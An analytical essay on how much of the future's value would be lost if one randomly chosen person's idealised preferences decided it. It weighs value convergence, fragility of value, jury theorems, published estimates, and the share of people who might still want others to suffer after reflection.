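Human brains are very similar, and many moral disagreements come from disagreements about facts. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, two people disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, so they would agree if they both knew what would happen.

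The same may be true of much deeper disagreements. A devout Catholic's ideal world has almost nothing in common with that of a hedonistic utilitarian, who thinks only pleasure matters. But if Catholicism is false, a Catholic who learned enough would stop believing it, and the same goes for a utilitarian if utilitarianism is false. So the conflict between the two doctrines doesn't show that the two people would still disagree once idealised. People who make this argument expect reflection to produce agreement on questions such as whether slavery is wrong. They don't expect it to produce agreement on which flavour of ice cream is best, but it doesn't need to, because each person can have the flavour they prefer.

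Idealising people's values removes most of the loss only if the disagreements that remain after correcting their errors are small, or are about things that people can have separately. Nobody has tested this, because nobody has ever corrected all of a person's errors.

In *The Moral Problem*, Michael Smith makes a stronger claim as part of the theory of rational advisers described earlier. He argues that saying somebody has a reason to do something implies that all fully rational people would want it done in those circumstances. If fully rational people wouldn't converge, there would be no such reasons. He thinks the agreement that moral argument has already produced is evidence that they would converge. He also considers a successful criminal who thinks he has reason to get rich however much it harms others. Smith calls him intellectually arrogant for giving no weight to the many people who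 have thought about the matter and disagree.

That charge works only if the criminal and his critics are trying to answer the same question. If each person's reasons depend on her own desires, other people's opinions are little evidence of what the criminal has reason to do. Critics such as David Sobel have objected that a person's desires can be well informed and consistent and still differ from everyone else's. Smith can reply that full rationality requires more than information and consistency, but he then has to say what else it requires without assuming the agreement he wants to prove.

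People might also converge because there is a moral truth for them to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Bostrom's speculation that philosophy has progressed slowly because human brains are very poorly suited to it. A mind much better suited to it might quickly answer questions that people have argued about for centuries.

Whether everyone would then agree depends on how people come to know moral truths. If these truths have no effect on the physical world, nothing leads people to believe them, and anyone who holds the right view does so by luck. If we detect moral truths through empathy, most people are able to detect them, though some have much less empathy than others. If moral truths follow from principles that anyone who reasons has to accept, as some Kantians believe, then any ruler who thinks for long enough should arrive at them.

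Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also thinks it shouldn't matter who starts the process, but for a different reason. He guesses that acting on his own idealised wishes would have almost the same result as acting on humanity's, perhaps because his idealised self would decide to consult everyone. This only requires people to be willing to hand the decision to the same procedure, even if they disagree about what a good future contains.

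Suppose a fraction $d$ of people would do this after reflection, and that the others would create futures worth on average a fraction $r$ of the aggregate's. The loss is then

$$L = (1-d)(1-r)$$

If half of all people would hand over the decision and the rest would achieve a fifth of the aggregate's value, the loss is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 40\%$. If nobody would hand it over, the loss is 80%.

Soares is probably right about himself, but he isn't representative of people in general. He describes his fellow researchers as people who take egalitarianism and concern for future minds for granted, and many people don't. Somebody who believes in consulting others may still want to consult only her own nation or church. Even two rulers who consult everyone could extrapolate people's values and combine the results in different ways.

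### Where reflection starts

The philosopher Sharon Street argues that what a person has reason to value is whatever follows from her own attitudes once she has made them coherent. Natural selection has shaped the most basic of these attitudes, such as our tendency to think that we should look after our children. If we had evolved more like lions, males might feel that they should kill another male's offspring. On Street's view, two people who start from different attitudes can still disagree after making them coherent, without either having made a mistake.

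Realists reply that evolution also gave us a general ability to reason, which has led us to mathematical truths that were no use to our ancestors and could lead us to moral truths in the same way. A more direct reply for the lottery is that all humans share an evolutionary history, so the comparison with lions suggests that people would agree with one another more than they would with lions. Street's view implies a large loss only if we also assume that differences in temperament, upbringing and culture survive reflection.

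MacAskill and Moorhouse give reasons to think that different people's idealised values would diverge, at least if there is no moral truth. Suppose that two people both become classical utilitarians after reflection. To converge, they would still have to agree on what happiness is, which brains or other physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including experiences nobody has ever had. If they don't both become utilitarians, they also have to agree on which other things are valuable and exactly how much of one is worth giving up for another. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that expecting shared human preferences to settle all this is like expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

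People would also choose different methods of reflection. For instance, one person may trust a strong intuition over a simple theory, while another does the opposite.

MacAskill and Moorhouse may be right that *exact* agreement is extremely unlikely without a moral truth. But the size of the loss depends on how bad a near miss is, and two people could choose different futures that are almost equally good.

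### How much a small difference costs

Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile was about minds that lack some part of human values. He also claimed that if someone gradually altered an exact specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of the resulting future would fall rapidly. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asks why this wouldn't apply to the differences between one human's values and another's.

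Some of his friends would be content to repeat a perfect experience forever, or to spend their lives in machines that simulate wonderful experiences. Yudkowsky thinks changes like these would destroy almost all value. If the friends would still feel this way after reflection, then by his standard they are not much better than a machine that turns the galaxies into paperclips.

Carlsmith's best example involves two groups of people who have much in common, including their styles of thinking and the blogs they write for. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, so with unlimited power they would fill the universe with bliss. Negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering, so they would be satisfied with an empty universe. Classical utilitarians might even disagree among themselves over slightly different definitions of perfect pleasure. Selfish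 people can disagree without any philosophical differences, because each wants good things for themselves.

The general argument concerns what happens when people search a very large number of options for the best one. Two people's preferences can agree well over familiar options and come apart over extreme ones. Whether this happens depends on the details. Suppose Ann and Ben each give every possible future a score, that the two sets of scores follow bell curves with correlation $\rho$, and that an average future counts as zero. If Ann's favourite is $z$ standard deviations above average on her scale, its expected score on Ben's scale is $\rho z$. Ben's own favourite, out of the same large number of futures, also scores about $z$. The fraction of the available value that Ben gets from Ann's choice is therefore about

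$$\frac{\rho z}{z} = \rho$$

If the correlation is 0.9, Ben loses about 10% whether Ann searches a thousand futures or a trillion. So a small difference in values doesn't have to be a disaster, however powerful the ruler is. It becomes one only if the correlation weakens at the extremes, and Carlsmith admits that anyone who makes the argument needs to say much more about when and why this happens.

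He quotes an explanation by the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines around San Francisco. The Red Line and the Green Line share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so passengers can take either, but after that the lines go to opposite ends of the map. Similarly, nearly every moral theory implies that we should give to charity and not steal from the poor, because people designed the theories to fit such cases. When Alexander follows the theories to their extremes, utilitarianism leads to a universe full of rats on heroin, and religious morality to people forever singing hymns inside giant cubes of semi-precious stone. If Alexander is right, today's agreement is poor evidence about what people would do with galaxies.

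Still, hardly anybody follows one principle to its extreme, and most people would be horrified by both of Alexander's futures. Whether an idealised person would still be horrified depends on how much more systematic idealisation makes her preferences. Carlsmith calls the expectation that people will converge "a strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis", which seems fair, but nobody has shown that idealised people would follow one principle to its extreme either.

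Carlsmith doesn't accept the argument's most extreme conclusion. Someone who did couldn't trust anyone else with the future, or even herself after reading a book that slightly changed her values. He thinks a great many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips.

One reader objected that if people with different values were a danger to each other, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive, since each newcomer reduces their share of power. Few of us think we would be better off with 800 million people in the world instead of eight billion. This is a good objection to the idea that other people's values are a threat whenever they have any power, but it is weaker against the worry about one ruler, because nobody today has to live in a stranger's ideal world. As Carlsmith points out, our way of living together mostly spares us from finding out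 what other people would do with total power.

#### If a few things matter far more than the rest

The value lost in a near miss also depends on how value is distributed over the things people might want. One hypothesis is that it follows a power law, so that a few of the things people find appealing are many orders of magnitude more valuable than all the others.

One argument for this starts from the fact that the 86 billion neurons in a human brain could instead make up about 430 rats or nearly 300 million very small worms. People disagree about which of the three would be best, but it would be surprising if they were all about equally good. A thousand times as many neurons could make a thousand people or a single enormous mind, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if ordinary human brains were the best choice. Advanced technology would offer far stranger options. If people stick to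 familiar things out of nostalgia, humanity might capture only a tiny fraction of the possible value, perhaps as little as $10^{-20}$.

A simple example shows how much the distribution matters. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to use a galaxy, and reflection leads each person to choose one of the best ten at random. That is impressive agreement, since everybody rejects the same 990 options. If value falls evenly from 1 for the best option to 0.999 for the next, 0.998 for the one after, and so on, the average choice is worth 0.9955. If the $k$-th best option is instead worth $1/k^2$, the average choice is worth

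$$\frac{1}{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{100}\right) \approx 0.155$$

The same amount of disagreement loses less than half a percent of the value in one case and about 85% in the other, compared with always choosing the best option.

One objection to the power-law hypothesis applies whether or not there is a moral truth. If there is one, people should find it and choose the best option. If there isn't, nothing can be enormously valuable unless somebody values it enormously, and hardly anyone cares about strange arrangements of matter. The realist half of this objection assumes that people are drawn to moral truths, and they may not be. The anti-realist half is better, because even after Ann has heard every argument, her values may be too vague to rank a mind the size of a star above a vast number of brief flashes of pleasure. If she is indifferent between the two,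 she loses nothing whichever one Ben chooses. But some people come to care about odd things by thinking about them, for instance when they conclude that the world's insects matter more than all its people.

A power law needn't increase the lottery's loss, because it makes the aggregate do worse too. If only one person in a million wants the most valuable use of the galaxies, the lottery and an equal split again do equally well. The aggregate then does better than the lottery only if it can improve on an equal split, for example by letting people trade.

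### Agreement and progress so far

People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't find this reassuring, because such things help people achieve almost any aim. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter will both want a cure for malaria. Once every disease is cured, the first may want people to enter a state of bliss in which they hardly desire anything, and the second will regard this as a disaster.

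Some of today's agreement also comes from social pressure. The Mormon Church practised polygamy for decades, but in 1890, after years of pressure from the American government, its president announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. A ruler with no one to please would not face this kind of pressure.

People also haven't reflected very much yet. If two people start in the same place and each walks ten metres in some direction, they will still be close together, but we can infer little from this about where they will be after a hundred miles. The comparison assumes that reflection is at least partly random wandering. If it is more like walking downhill, people from different places could end up in the same valley, and we can infer little about that from the first ten metres either.

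Others are hopeful because many societies have abolished slavery and given women the vote, and surveys show values shifting in similar directions as countries get richer. Soares asks us to imagine how terrible it would have been if the ancient Romans had made their morals permanent. But we are judging the Romans by our own values, so moral change since then would look like progress to us even if it had been random.

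MacAskill and Moorhouse offer other explanations of the trend that give no reason to expect it to continue. Liberal values may have spread because they suited industrial economies, or because countries that traded with each other had to get along. Both conditions could disappear when machines do all the work. If China had industrialised first, or Germany had won the Second World War, values might have changed in a different direction.

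They also argue that progress looks less steady from any particular moral view. For a total utilitarian, small families may have been a great loss. If American women had continued to have at least four children each, as they did until the late nineteenth century, the United States would now have more than a billion people. Many of the groups that won better treatment did so partly by protesting. Chickens can't protest, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. Future digital minds might also be unable to complain if their designers make them enjoy their servitude.

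The historical record is weak evidence about whether idealised people would agree, because it consists of *actual* preferences changing under all sorts of pressure.

### Knowing what is right and wanting it

Even if there is a moral truth and everybody can find it, people may not act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the truth to strike most people as weird, or even alien. Philosophers disagree about whether a person who sincerely believes that something is right must have some motivation to do it. If so, people may avoid learning truths that would make them act against their own interests, much as they avoid lectures about giving to charity. If not, they may accept the truth and ignore it, much as many people agree that they should give more to charity but don't.

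MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine someone choosing a birthday present for their partner. After countless years of ethical reflection, this person might conclude that their partner's interests matter no more than a stranger's, and that the money should go elsewhere. Few people would cancel the present on those grounds. A quick explanation from their wiser self might not persuade them either, just as a short talk on online privacy would not have persuaded a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

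These are strong reasons to doubt that real people would follow their idealised selves. But much of this doubt doesn't apply to the comparison here, which takes for granted that people act on their idealised preferences. The only question is what those preferences are. A ruler can't avoid the lecture if idealisation already includes it. An idealised person might still know what is right and not care, and then it matters how many people do care. If a tenth of them do, the lottery has a 10% chance of picking one.

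Self-interest might lead people to what is good even if they aren't aiming at it. On one view, goodness is a property of experiences that we perceive directly, so having a good experience tends to make us believe that it is good. Selfish people would then gradually discover the same wonderful experiences while seeking them only for themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse see some merit in this view but wouldn't rely on it. The best experiences may be so alien that nobody could have them and remain the same person, just as a bat can't find out what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. Even if a ruler did discover the best experience, they would have no selfish reason to share it.

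MacAskill and Moorhouse find two extreme possibilities each more plausible than the common view that humans would converge with each other after reflection while aliens and AI systems would reach different values. The first is that many kinds of minds, including humans, would converge. This should happen if the arguments for the right moral view are better than the rest, or if minds can recognise the value of good experiences by having them. The second is that even humans wouldn't fully converge, because if neither of these conditions holds, being human isn't enough to lead people to exactly the same values.

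On this view, intermediate estimates of the loss can be misleading. Suppose there is a 30% chance that almost everyone converges, so that the loss is zero, and a 70% chance that they don't, in which case a random person achieves a tenth of the aggregate's value. The expected loss is $0.7 \times 0.9 = 63\%$, but the actual loss is either zero or 90%. This assumes that value is fragile. If outcomes close to the ideal are nearly as good as the ideal itself, ordinary human similarity could still make the loss small.

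### What a crowd can find and one person can miss

If there is a moral truth and reflection leads only some people to it, asking everyone can improve the chance of finding it, apart from any benefit of compromise. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about juries that explains why. Suppose several judges vote on a question with two possible answers, each is right with the same probability $p$, above one half, and their errors are independent. Then the majority is more likely to be right than any single judge, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of judges grows.

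With three judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right if all three are, or if exactly two are:

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648$$

With 101 judges, at least 51 have to be right, and the probability of this is

$$\sum_{k=51}^{101} \binom{101}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{101-k} \approx 0.98$$

Suppose the future is worth 1 if whoever decides has the right answer and 0 otherwise. It is then worth 0.98 on average if the majority decides, and 0.6 if a randomly chosen judge does. Choosing a judge at random therefore loses $1 - 0.6/0.98$, or about 39%, of the value expected under majority rule.

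The theorem doesn't apply when judges tend to make the same errors. Suppose that 75% of the time the arguments people find persuasive point towards the truth, and each judge is right with probability 0.7. The rest of the time the arguments mislead, and that probability is 0.3. A single judge is still right 60% of the time, since $0.75 \times 0.7 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.6$. But the majority is now almost always right when the arguments are good and almost always wrong when they are misleading, so it is right about 75% of the time, however many more judges are added. The lottery's loss falls to $1 - 0.6/0.75 = 20\%$, because the majority is right less often than before while a single judge is right just as often.

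If people are wrong more often than not, a majority vote is less likely to be right than one person chosen at random. If each of the 101 judges is right 40% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

Idealisation affects both how accurate people's judgements are and how independent their errors are. If reflection makes each person right 95% of the time, the lottery can lose no more than about 5%, because the aggregate can't be right more than 100% of the time. But if everyone learns the same facts from the same AI adviser, any mistakes it makes will mislead them all. Shared mistakes also reduce the lottery's loss, but only by making the aggregate's future worse.

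Questions about the far future have more than two possible answers, so a vote can pick the right one even if very few voters do. Suppose that 1% of people find the truth and the rest are spread evenly over 1,000 different mistakes. Each mistake gets about 0.1% of the votes, so the truth wins by ten to one. A lottery that lets one random person decide would find the truth only 1% of the time, so it loses 99% of the value in expectation. But if 2% of people make the same attractive mistake, that mistake wins the vote, and the lottery does better because it still has a 1% chance of finding the truth.

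All of this concerns votes about what is *true*, but the aggregates described earlier add up what people want, which does not pool their evidence. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a procedure for giving people what they want can have very different results from one for combining their best guesses about what is right. If 51 judges want a future because they have correctly concluded that it is best, and 50 want another slightly more strongly for selfish reasons, adding up their utilities could select the worse future.

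A single ruler who wanted the truth could also hold the vote herself and follow the result. She could even consult simulated copies of herself. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people with advanced AI to be able to run billions of simulated reflections, from different starting points and using different methods. This would correct the random errors in her thinking, but it would do less to correct errors that come from her character, because most of the copies would share them.

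### Published guesses about a future that humans steer

Nobody has published a careful estimate of how much value the future would lose if it followed a random person's idealised preferences. Some people have guessed how good the future would be if humans steered it, but their guesses measure different things.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given that humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. By *Convergence and Compromise* in 2025, he had raised this to between 5% and 10%, after first considering a figure closer to 10%. The figure of below 10% in his *Better Futures* is based on this range. But he and Moorhouse put more hope in trade between people who disagree than in convergence, so a future under a single ruler might be considerably worse. *Beyond Existential Risk* also rejects the argument that possible futures are either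 excellent or nearly worthless because a surviving society will very likely converge on a near-best form.

In 2022, Soares gave odds for a world in which humans never build superintelligent AI and no aliens take over. He developed his categories with Rob Bensinger. The percentages below are converted from his odds.

| Outcome | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| At least 95% of the possible value | 10 | 14% |
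| Less than that, but at least as good as a cosmos full of glorious human civilisations | 50 | 68% |
| Worse, but at least as good as a cosmos full of fairly happy lives like those of 2022 | 2 | 3% |
| Worse still, but no worse than an empty cosmos, with plenty of conscious life | 5 | 7% |
| The same, with little or no conscious life | 5 | 7% |
| Worse than an empty cosmos | 1 | 1% |

Soares called such numbers rough and unstable, and didn't derive them from a model. They may be compatible with MacAskill's, though they look far more optimistic, because the second row sets no limit on how much of the possible value is missing. Soares also thought that giving up superintelligence would probably make the future worse by orders of magnitude. A cosmos full of glorious civilisations could therefore still be worth only 1% of the best one.

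His optimism also depends on people being free to leave. If groups can always set off for new stars when their society goes wrong, he expects some of them to find a good way of living eventually. He sees a big chance that, without that freedom, humanity would fall into a bad state and stay there. A ruler who controlled every star could take that freedom away.

Vinding, in *Thoughts on AI pause*, reports that Tomasik sees a 52% chance that an advanced AI under human control would lead to less suffering than an uncontrolled one. On that estimate, an evaluator who cares mainly about suffering should think human control only slightly more likely than not to be better, without yet considering which humans are in control.

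## Cruel, indifferent and small-scale preferences

Which humans are in control matters most if a few of them would do something terrible. In the example at the start, one horrible ruler in ten outweighed nine good ones. So to estimate the lottery's loss, we need to know how many people would, after reflection, still want others to suffer, and how much of the cosmos they would use to make that happen.

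In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, which he wrote quickly in April 2026, Habryka argues that even people with terrible reputations would probably want good things in the end. He sets a low bar, comparing Putin's idealised preferences with those of a random non-human mammal, those of a present-day language model left to itself, and an empty universe. A future could be better than all of these and still miss most of the value that everyone's aggregated preferences would achieve. But his reasons for expecting cruelty to fade apply to anyone the lottery might pick, and readers disputed all of them.

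### Cruelty as a tool

Habryka thinks rulers are cruel mainly because their position requires it. He points out that Putin has friends, and almost certainly has people he loves and a sense of beauty much like everyone else's. Putin probably loves being admired, but his admirers don't need to suffer for that, and their suffering might even spoil it a little.

Thane Ruthenis, commenting on Habryka's essay, replied that some rulers get a pleasure from terrorising people that they can't get from being admired. Many other people enjoy having a group that it's acceptable to be cruel to. A world made to suit them might contain a population created solely to suffer their cruelty.

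People could also develop a taste for cruelty because it was useful to them. Someone who had to be ruthless for thirty years may come to value ruthlessness, and defend it when he no longer needs it. Habryka expects reflection to undo this, because people who think carefully about their values try to discount whatever they picked up by accident. That seems right for habits a person regards as accidents, but a ruler might regard ruthlessness as the best thing he learned in those hard years.

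Some historical evidence supports the pessimists. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on movements such as Nazism and totalitarian communism, defines fanatics as people who are certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into the sacred and the evil, and will use any means. It attributes about 174 million deaths since 1800 to fanatical actors, or 69% of all deaths from mass violence. Hitler, Lenin and Mao all advocated violence years before they held power, so holding power wasn't what led them to support it. The figures depend on the essay's judgements about which killings were fanatical. The killings also reflect actual preferences, and many of the killers held false beliefs about their victims that an idealised person would no longer hold.

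One commenter suggested that sadists really want a feeling, which technology could give them directly, without victims. Another distinguished between things people stop wanting when they stop enjoying them, such as watching films, and things they want regardless, such as looking after their children. This commenter put power over others in the first group, but wasn't confident enough to risk the world on it.

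Habryka rejects this argument, although it would help his case. If a sadist wants only the feeling, the same could be true of every other wish, and most people would end up choosing a machine that makes them feel they have what they want. He doesn't expect that to happen. A ruler who values real dominance would presumably feel cheated if his victims turned out to be empty puppets, much as a parent would if her children turned out to be puppets.

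### Hatred that survives reflection

Habryka sees hatred as largely instinctive. He expects it to change a lot once people have everything they need and can think at length, away from the quarrel that caused it. He also argues that most people whose minds are intact would rather have true beliefs than false ones, because true beliefs are so useful. Another commenter traced much anger and malice to fear, hurt and low self-worth. If that is right, people who feel safe and understand themselves better should become kinder, although the result may depend on the order in which they learn things.

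Kaj Sotala described a kind of hatred that might survive reflection. Suppose a ruler hates a man called Bob so obsessively that any thought of Bob makes him need to hurt Bob more. The ruler may recognise this as a miserable compulsion and be glad to lose it. But if the hatred feels like part of who he is, he will notice that giving it up would mean less pain for Bob, so he has a reason to reflect in a way that preserves the hatred, and by his own standards that reflection works perfectly well.

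The desire for retribution might survive in another way. Habryka assumes that religious people who want sinners to burn in hell want it because they believe God does, and that they would stop wanting it if they learned there is no God. One commenter replied that hell may have become part of their picture of a just world, in which case the desire no longer depends on believing in God. Another argued that a ruler with unlimited power has in effect become a god, so if she used to believe that God approves of hell, she can now approve of it herself.

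Some careful thinkers have even believed that people in heaven would enjoy seeing others punished in hell. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* quotes the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who wrote that "the blessed will rejoice in the punishment of the wicked". The American preacher Jonathan Edwards thought the sight of hell would make the saints happier forever. Both men reasoned from what they took to be facts about God, so we can't tell from their conclusions whether they would have wanted hell without those beliefs.

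The same essay singles out malevolence and fanaticism because they put a positive value on harm and can resist reflection. Some people with malevolent traits would get rid of them if they could, while others think empathy is a weakness. The share of people who would be cruel after idealisation depends directly on how many belong to each group, which is unknown.

A reader who replied to Habryka argued that indifference is as stable as goodness, because good people will try to stay good and someone who doesn't care about others has no reason to make himself care. A second reader answered that such a person will still want to go on living and thinking new thoughts, and some of those may lead him to care, especially once the habits of a stressful life have faded. It is hard to say who is right without knowing whether concern for others comes from understanding them. It may not, since a person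 could know everything about pain and still not care when others feel it.

Habryka doubts that anyone is indifferent to *everybody*, partly because most biological traits lie on a spectrum. Steven Byrnes replied that one person's feelings about another can range from compassion through indifference to pleasure in their suffering, so the existence of a spectrum doesn't show that everyone is at the kind end.

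### Revenge and scale

Even if the ruler still hates Bob after reflection, Habryka thinks the future could be good, because the ruler can torture Bob forever on the old Earth while everyone else fills the galaxies with happy lives. Thousands of enemies would also take up very little room. The ruler would have to create enormous numbers of new victims to ruin the future, and Habryka thinks few people would hold the odd philosophical views that might make a trillion copies of Bob seem like a better revenge than one.

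Some arithmetic shows how strong this argument is. Let $s$ be the share of the cosmos that the ruler devotes to torment, let $g$ be the value of a future without any, and let $w$ be how many times worse it is to fill a region with torment than it is good to fill it with the best possible lives. The value of the ruler's future is then

$$V = (1-s)g - sw$$

If $g = 0.8$ and the ruler sets aside one star out of $10^{20}$ for torment, the future is worse than an empty universe only if $w$ is above about $8 \times 10^{19}$. If the ruler sets aside 1% of the cosmos instead, $w$ only has to exceed about 79. Whether the ruler's desire for revenge grows with resources therefore matters far more than whether the ruler has it at all.

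Sotala thinks an obsessive hater wouldn't consult any philosophical theory about copies. Once Bob is in as much pain as possible, the ruler may be furious that Bob can't suffer any more, and only making another Bob feels like progress. The relief never lasts, so he keeps making more Bobs. Sotala also imagines a ruler without any particular enemy, like the people who post flashing images on forums for epileptics because they find it funny. This ruler might torture a trillion Bobs just to be able to say he had done it.

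Another commenter argued that people who love cruelty could find as much depth in it as others find in art, and might want to explore new varieties and share them with the people they love. Nobody expects art lovers to be satisfied with the paintings that already exist on Earth, so the commenter saw no reason to expect torturers to be satisfied with one planet. Habryka accepted that an active desire for torture is a much harder case than hatred of particular people, but said it is extremely rare. He put the chance that Putin has it at about 3%, and said that reports of such people in power almost always turn out to be propaganda.

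### Suffering as a by-product

Somebody could also fill the cosmos with suffering without wanting to. Factory farms, for example, exist because people want cheap meat. Habryka thinks better technology would end this suffering, because the ideal cow for making meat is an unconscious mass of fat and muscle cells, or more likely an industrial process. Animals can suffer because suffering helped their ancestors survive, and a mind built from scratch for some other purpose wouldn't need it. If suffering turned out to be useful, a ruler who cared even slightly about it would find a way to avoid it.

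He applies the same reasoning to rulers who want crowds of admirers or enemies to defeat. A perfect admirer, designed only to admire, might lack most of the mental capacities that make suffering possible.

One commenter asked why this argument should apply only to bad things. If the perfect admirer has no inner life, the perfect friend or the perfect grateful citizen may not have one either. Habryka expects ordinary rulers to create flourishing people with human interests and human stories, which assumes that these rulers care whether other people really feel happy. If they care only whether people look happy, the optimised version could be a universe of cheerful machines that feel nothing. In that case, optimisation would avoid most of the accidental suffering but also make the average ruler's future less valuable.

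Habryka expects people to create none of what they are indifferent to, but this also doesn't cover things that come as part of something they want. A ruler who cares more about authentic nature than about animals might fill planets with wilderness, including animals that starve or are eaten alive, even if she isn't cruel.

A slight concern for suffering is also not enough if avoiding it means giving up a lot. In the discussion of *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, one participant imagined that the most effective way to make AI systems obedient might be painful for them. The essay is fairly optimistic about such cases, because most people seem to care somewhat about the welfare of animals and strangers, and better technology should make kindness easier. The participant replied that technology can also make cruelty easier, as it did with factory farming.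 Whichever effect is larger, indifferent people are easier to deal with than people who want suffering, because someone who is merely selfish might agree to avoid it in return for something else.

Ambition could also lead someone to harm others. Another commenter suspected that somebody like Putin would want more than one region of the universe and would pick fights with distant civilisations. Habryka thought a superintelligent adviser would warn such a person that this was a mistake. The commenter replied that it might not be a mistake by that person's own standards, if he cares less than most people about the worst things that could happen.

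### Rulers who leave the universe unused

A ruler can also waste the cosmos without hurting anyone. Habryka pictured cruelty on one planet and flourishing everywhere else. A commenter replied by questioning why a selfish ruler would bother to make everywhere else flourish. He might just store nearly all the matter within reach to live longer, and keep a small group of people around him. If he terrorises them, his world contains about as much cruelty as happiness. The future might be slightly good or slightly bad, but it is worth almost nothing on a cosmic scale.

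Habryka replied that the vast majority of people want children and want their children to have children, and that this would eventually fill the cosmos. Even at 1% growth a year, eight billion people would become $10^{20}$, or one for every star in the earlier example, in about 2,300 years if they could travel instantly. But a ruler who wants grandchildren may not want a thousand generations of descendants. He also may not want *other* people to have descendants, and they can't settle any stars without his permission.

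Zach Stein-Perlman worried that somebody like Putin might never reflect at all, even with a superintelligent AI at his command. People don't like changing their minds, and he might ignore advice that sounds strange or implies that he is a bad person. He might not even send out the probes needed to settle other galaxies. Habryka found such stagnation hard to imagine over thousands of years, because Putin clearly understands the value of intelligence and would be very unlikely to want less of it. This is a good reason to expect him to learn more facts and get better at planning, but he could do both without ever questioning what he wants.

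Idealised preferences include reflection by definition, so a ruler's refusal to reflect is a problem only when actual preferences decide the future. But some people might leave the universe empty even after reflection. One reader gave the examples of a Buddhist who concludes that only the end of all life can end suffering, and an environmentalist who decides that intelligence is the problem. Someone who believes that death gives life its meaning could make everybody mortal forever.

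Other people might be too particular. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes "fussy" preferences, under which nearly every arrangement of matter is immoral, even one full of happy people. A ruler with such preferences would forbid almost everything that others think is worth doing, so most of the future's value would be lost even if she punished no one.

### What the guesses measure

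Several readers estimated how common cruelty would be after idealisation. The one who imagined Hitler learning about his own mind guessed very roughly that 5% to 50% of people are "CEV-monsters", who would still hurt others for its own sake even with complete knowledge and security. Another reader asked whether he was counting people who value justice for its own sake. He replied that punishment in proportion to the harm done seemed fair to him and eternal torture for unbelief monstrous, but he wasn't sure where to draw the line.

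A third reader wanted to separate cruelty that grows with the size of the population from cruelty that doesn't. He could perhaps believe that 5% to 50% of people would take revenge on particular enemies in an otherwise pleasant future, though he doubted the share was that large. He thought that fewer than 5% would want *large-scale* suffering after reflection, and that the world would look very different if the share were higher. A fourth guessed that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy when they are under no pressure.

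The guesses range from 1% to 50%, but some of them are compatible. Suppose 20% of people would torture a personal enemy forever and 1% would create new victims without limit. The first reader's estimate could then be correct if he counts everyone who would torture an enemy, and the third reader's low estimate would also be correct. Only the 1% would have much effect on a typical evaluator's expected value.

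Habryka's guesses about Putin also suggest how likely the lottery is to pick someone who wants torture for its own sake. He places Putin at roughly the 90th percentile of evil and thinks there is a 3% chance that Putin wants this. If the chance rises with evil, it is at most 3% for the 90% of people below Putin. If it averages 10% among the rest, the share of the whole population who want torture for its own sake is at most $0.9 \times 3\% + 0.1 \times 10\% = 3.7\%$. The 10% figure is invented, and most of the uncertainty is about that top tenth.

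#### A survey about hell

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* includes a survey of 1,084 people about extreme punishment. It reports the share of respondents who met three conditions. They had to agree that people should build a hell for the wicked, with extreme and endless suffering, if there isn't one already. They had to choose "forever" when asked separately how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain. And they had to say that at least 1% of humanity deserves this. The share was between 11% and 14% in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and between 19% and 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

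One per cent of the people alive today is about 80 million. Requiring all three answers makes it unlikely that many respondents just ticked the wrong box, but their answers had no consequences, and someone who approves of hell in a survey might be horrified by a single real victim. The survey also measures actual rather than idealised preferences, and some respondents presumably think that hell already exists and that God has good reasons for it. Such beliefs can't be the whole explanation, since the share was higher in largely secular China than in Pakistan.

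To estimate from these answers what share of rulers would ruin the future, we need to know how many people would change their minds after reflection, and how many of the rest would punish people not yet born. If 15% of people hold this view, a tenth of them keep it, and half of those apply it to all future generations, the share is $0.15 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.75\%$. If half keep it and all of those apply it to future generations, the share is 7.5%. A ruler might also make sure that nobody evil is ever born, which would leave her no one new to punish, though Ruthenis wasn't confident that zealots would prefer this.

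The same essay estimates that 500 million to a billion people, or 6% to 12% of humanity, are ideological fanatics. It counts religious fundamentalists, extreme nationalists and radical communists, and uses support for ideological violence as the main sign of fanaticism. For example, it extrapolates from a survey of 19 African countries that about 15% of Africa's Christians think violence against civilians in defence of Christianity can sometimes or often be justified.

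Habryka strongly objected to this estimate. The essay describes the most ardent fanatics as people who are certain of everything and can't be reasoned with, and he thinks the number who fit that description is at least a thousand times lower. He argues that most people who behave fanatically do so because everybody around them does, and would stop if those people stopped. Sotala thought the description was of an extreme and wasn't meant to apply to everyone counted. The essay does say that fanaticism is a matter of degree and that many fanatics can reform. On either reading, 6% to 12% is a poor estimate of how many people would want suffering after reflection, because supporting violence for a cause is different from wanting endless torture, and the cause may depend on mistaken beliefs.

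#### Psychopathy and sadism

The discussion also contains rough figures for psychopathy. The reader who guessed that 1% of people are more sadistic than empathetic mentioned an estimate that about 10% lack empathy, and added that probably hardly anyone lacks it completely. A commenter under Habryka's essay estimated that about 3% of people have blunted emotions. These figures differ partly because people draw the line in different places, and neither measures sadism. Somebody who feels little for others might neglect them, or leave most of the universe unused, without wanting anyone to suffer.

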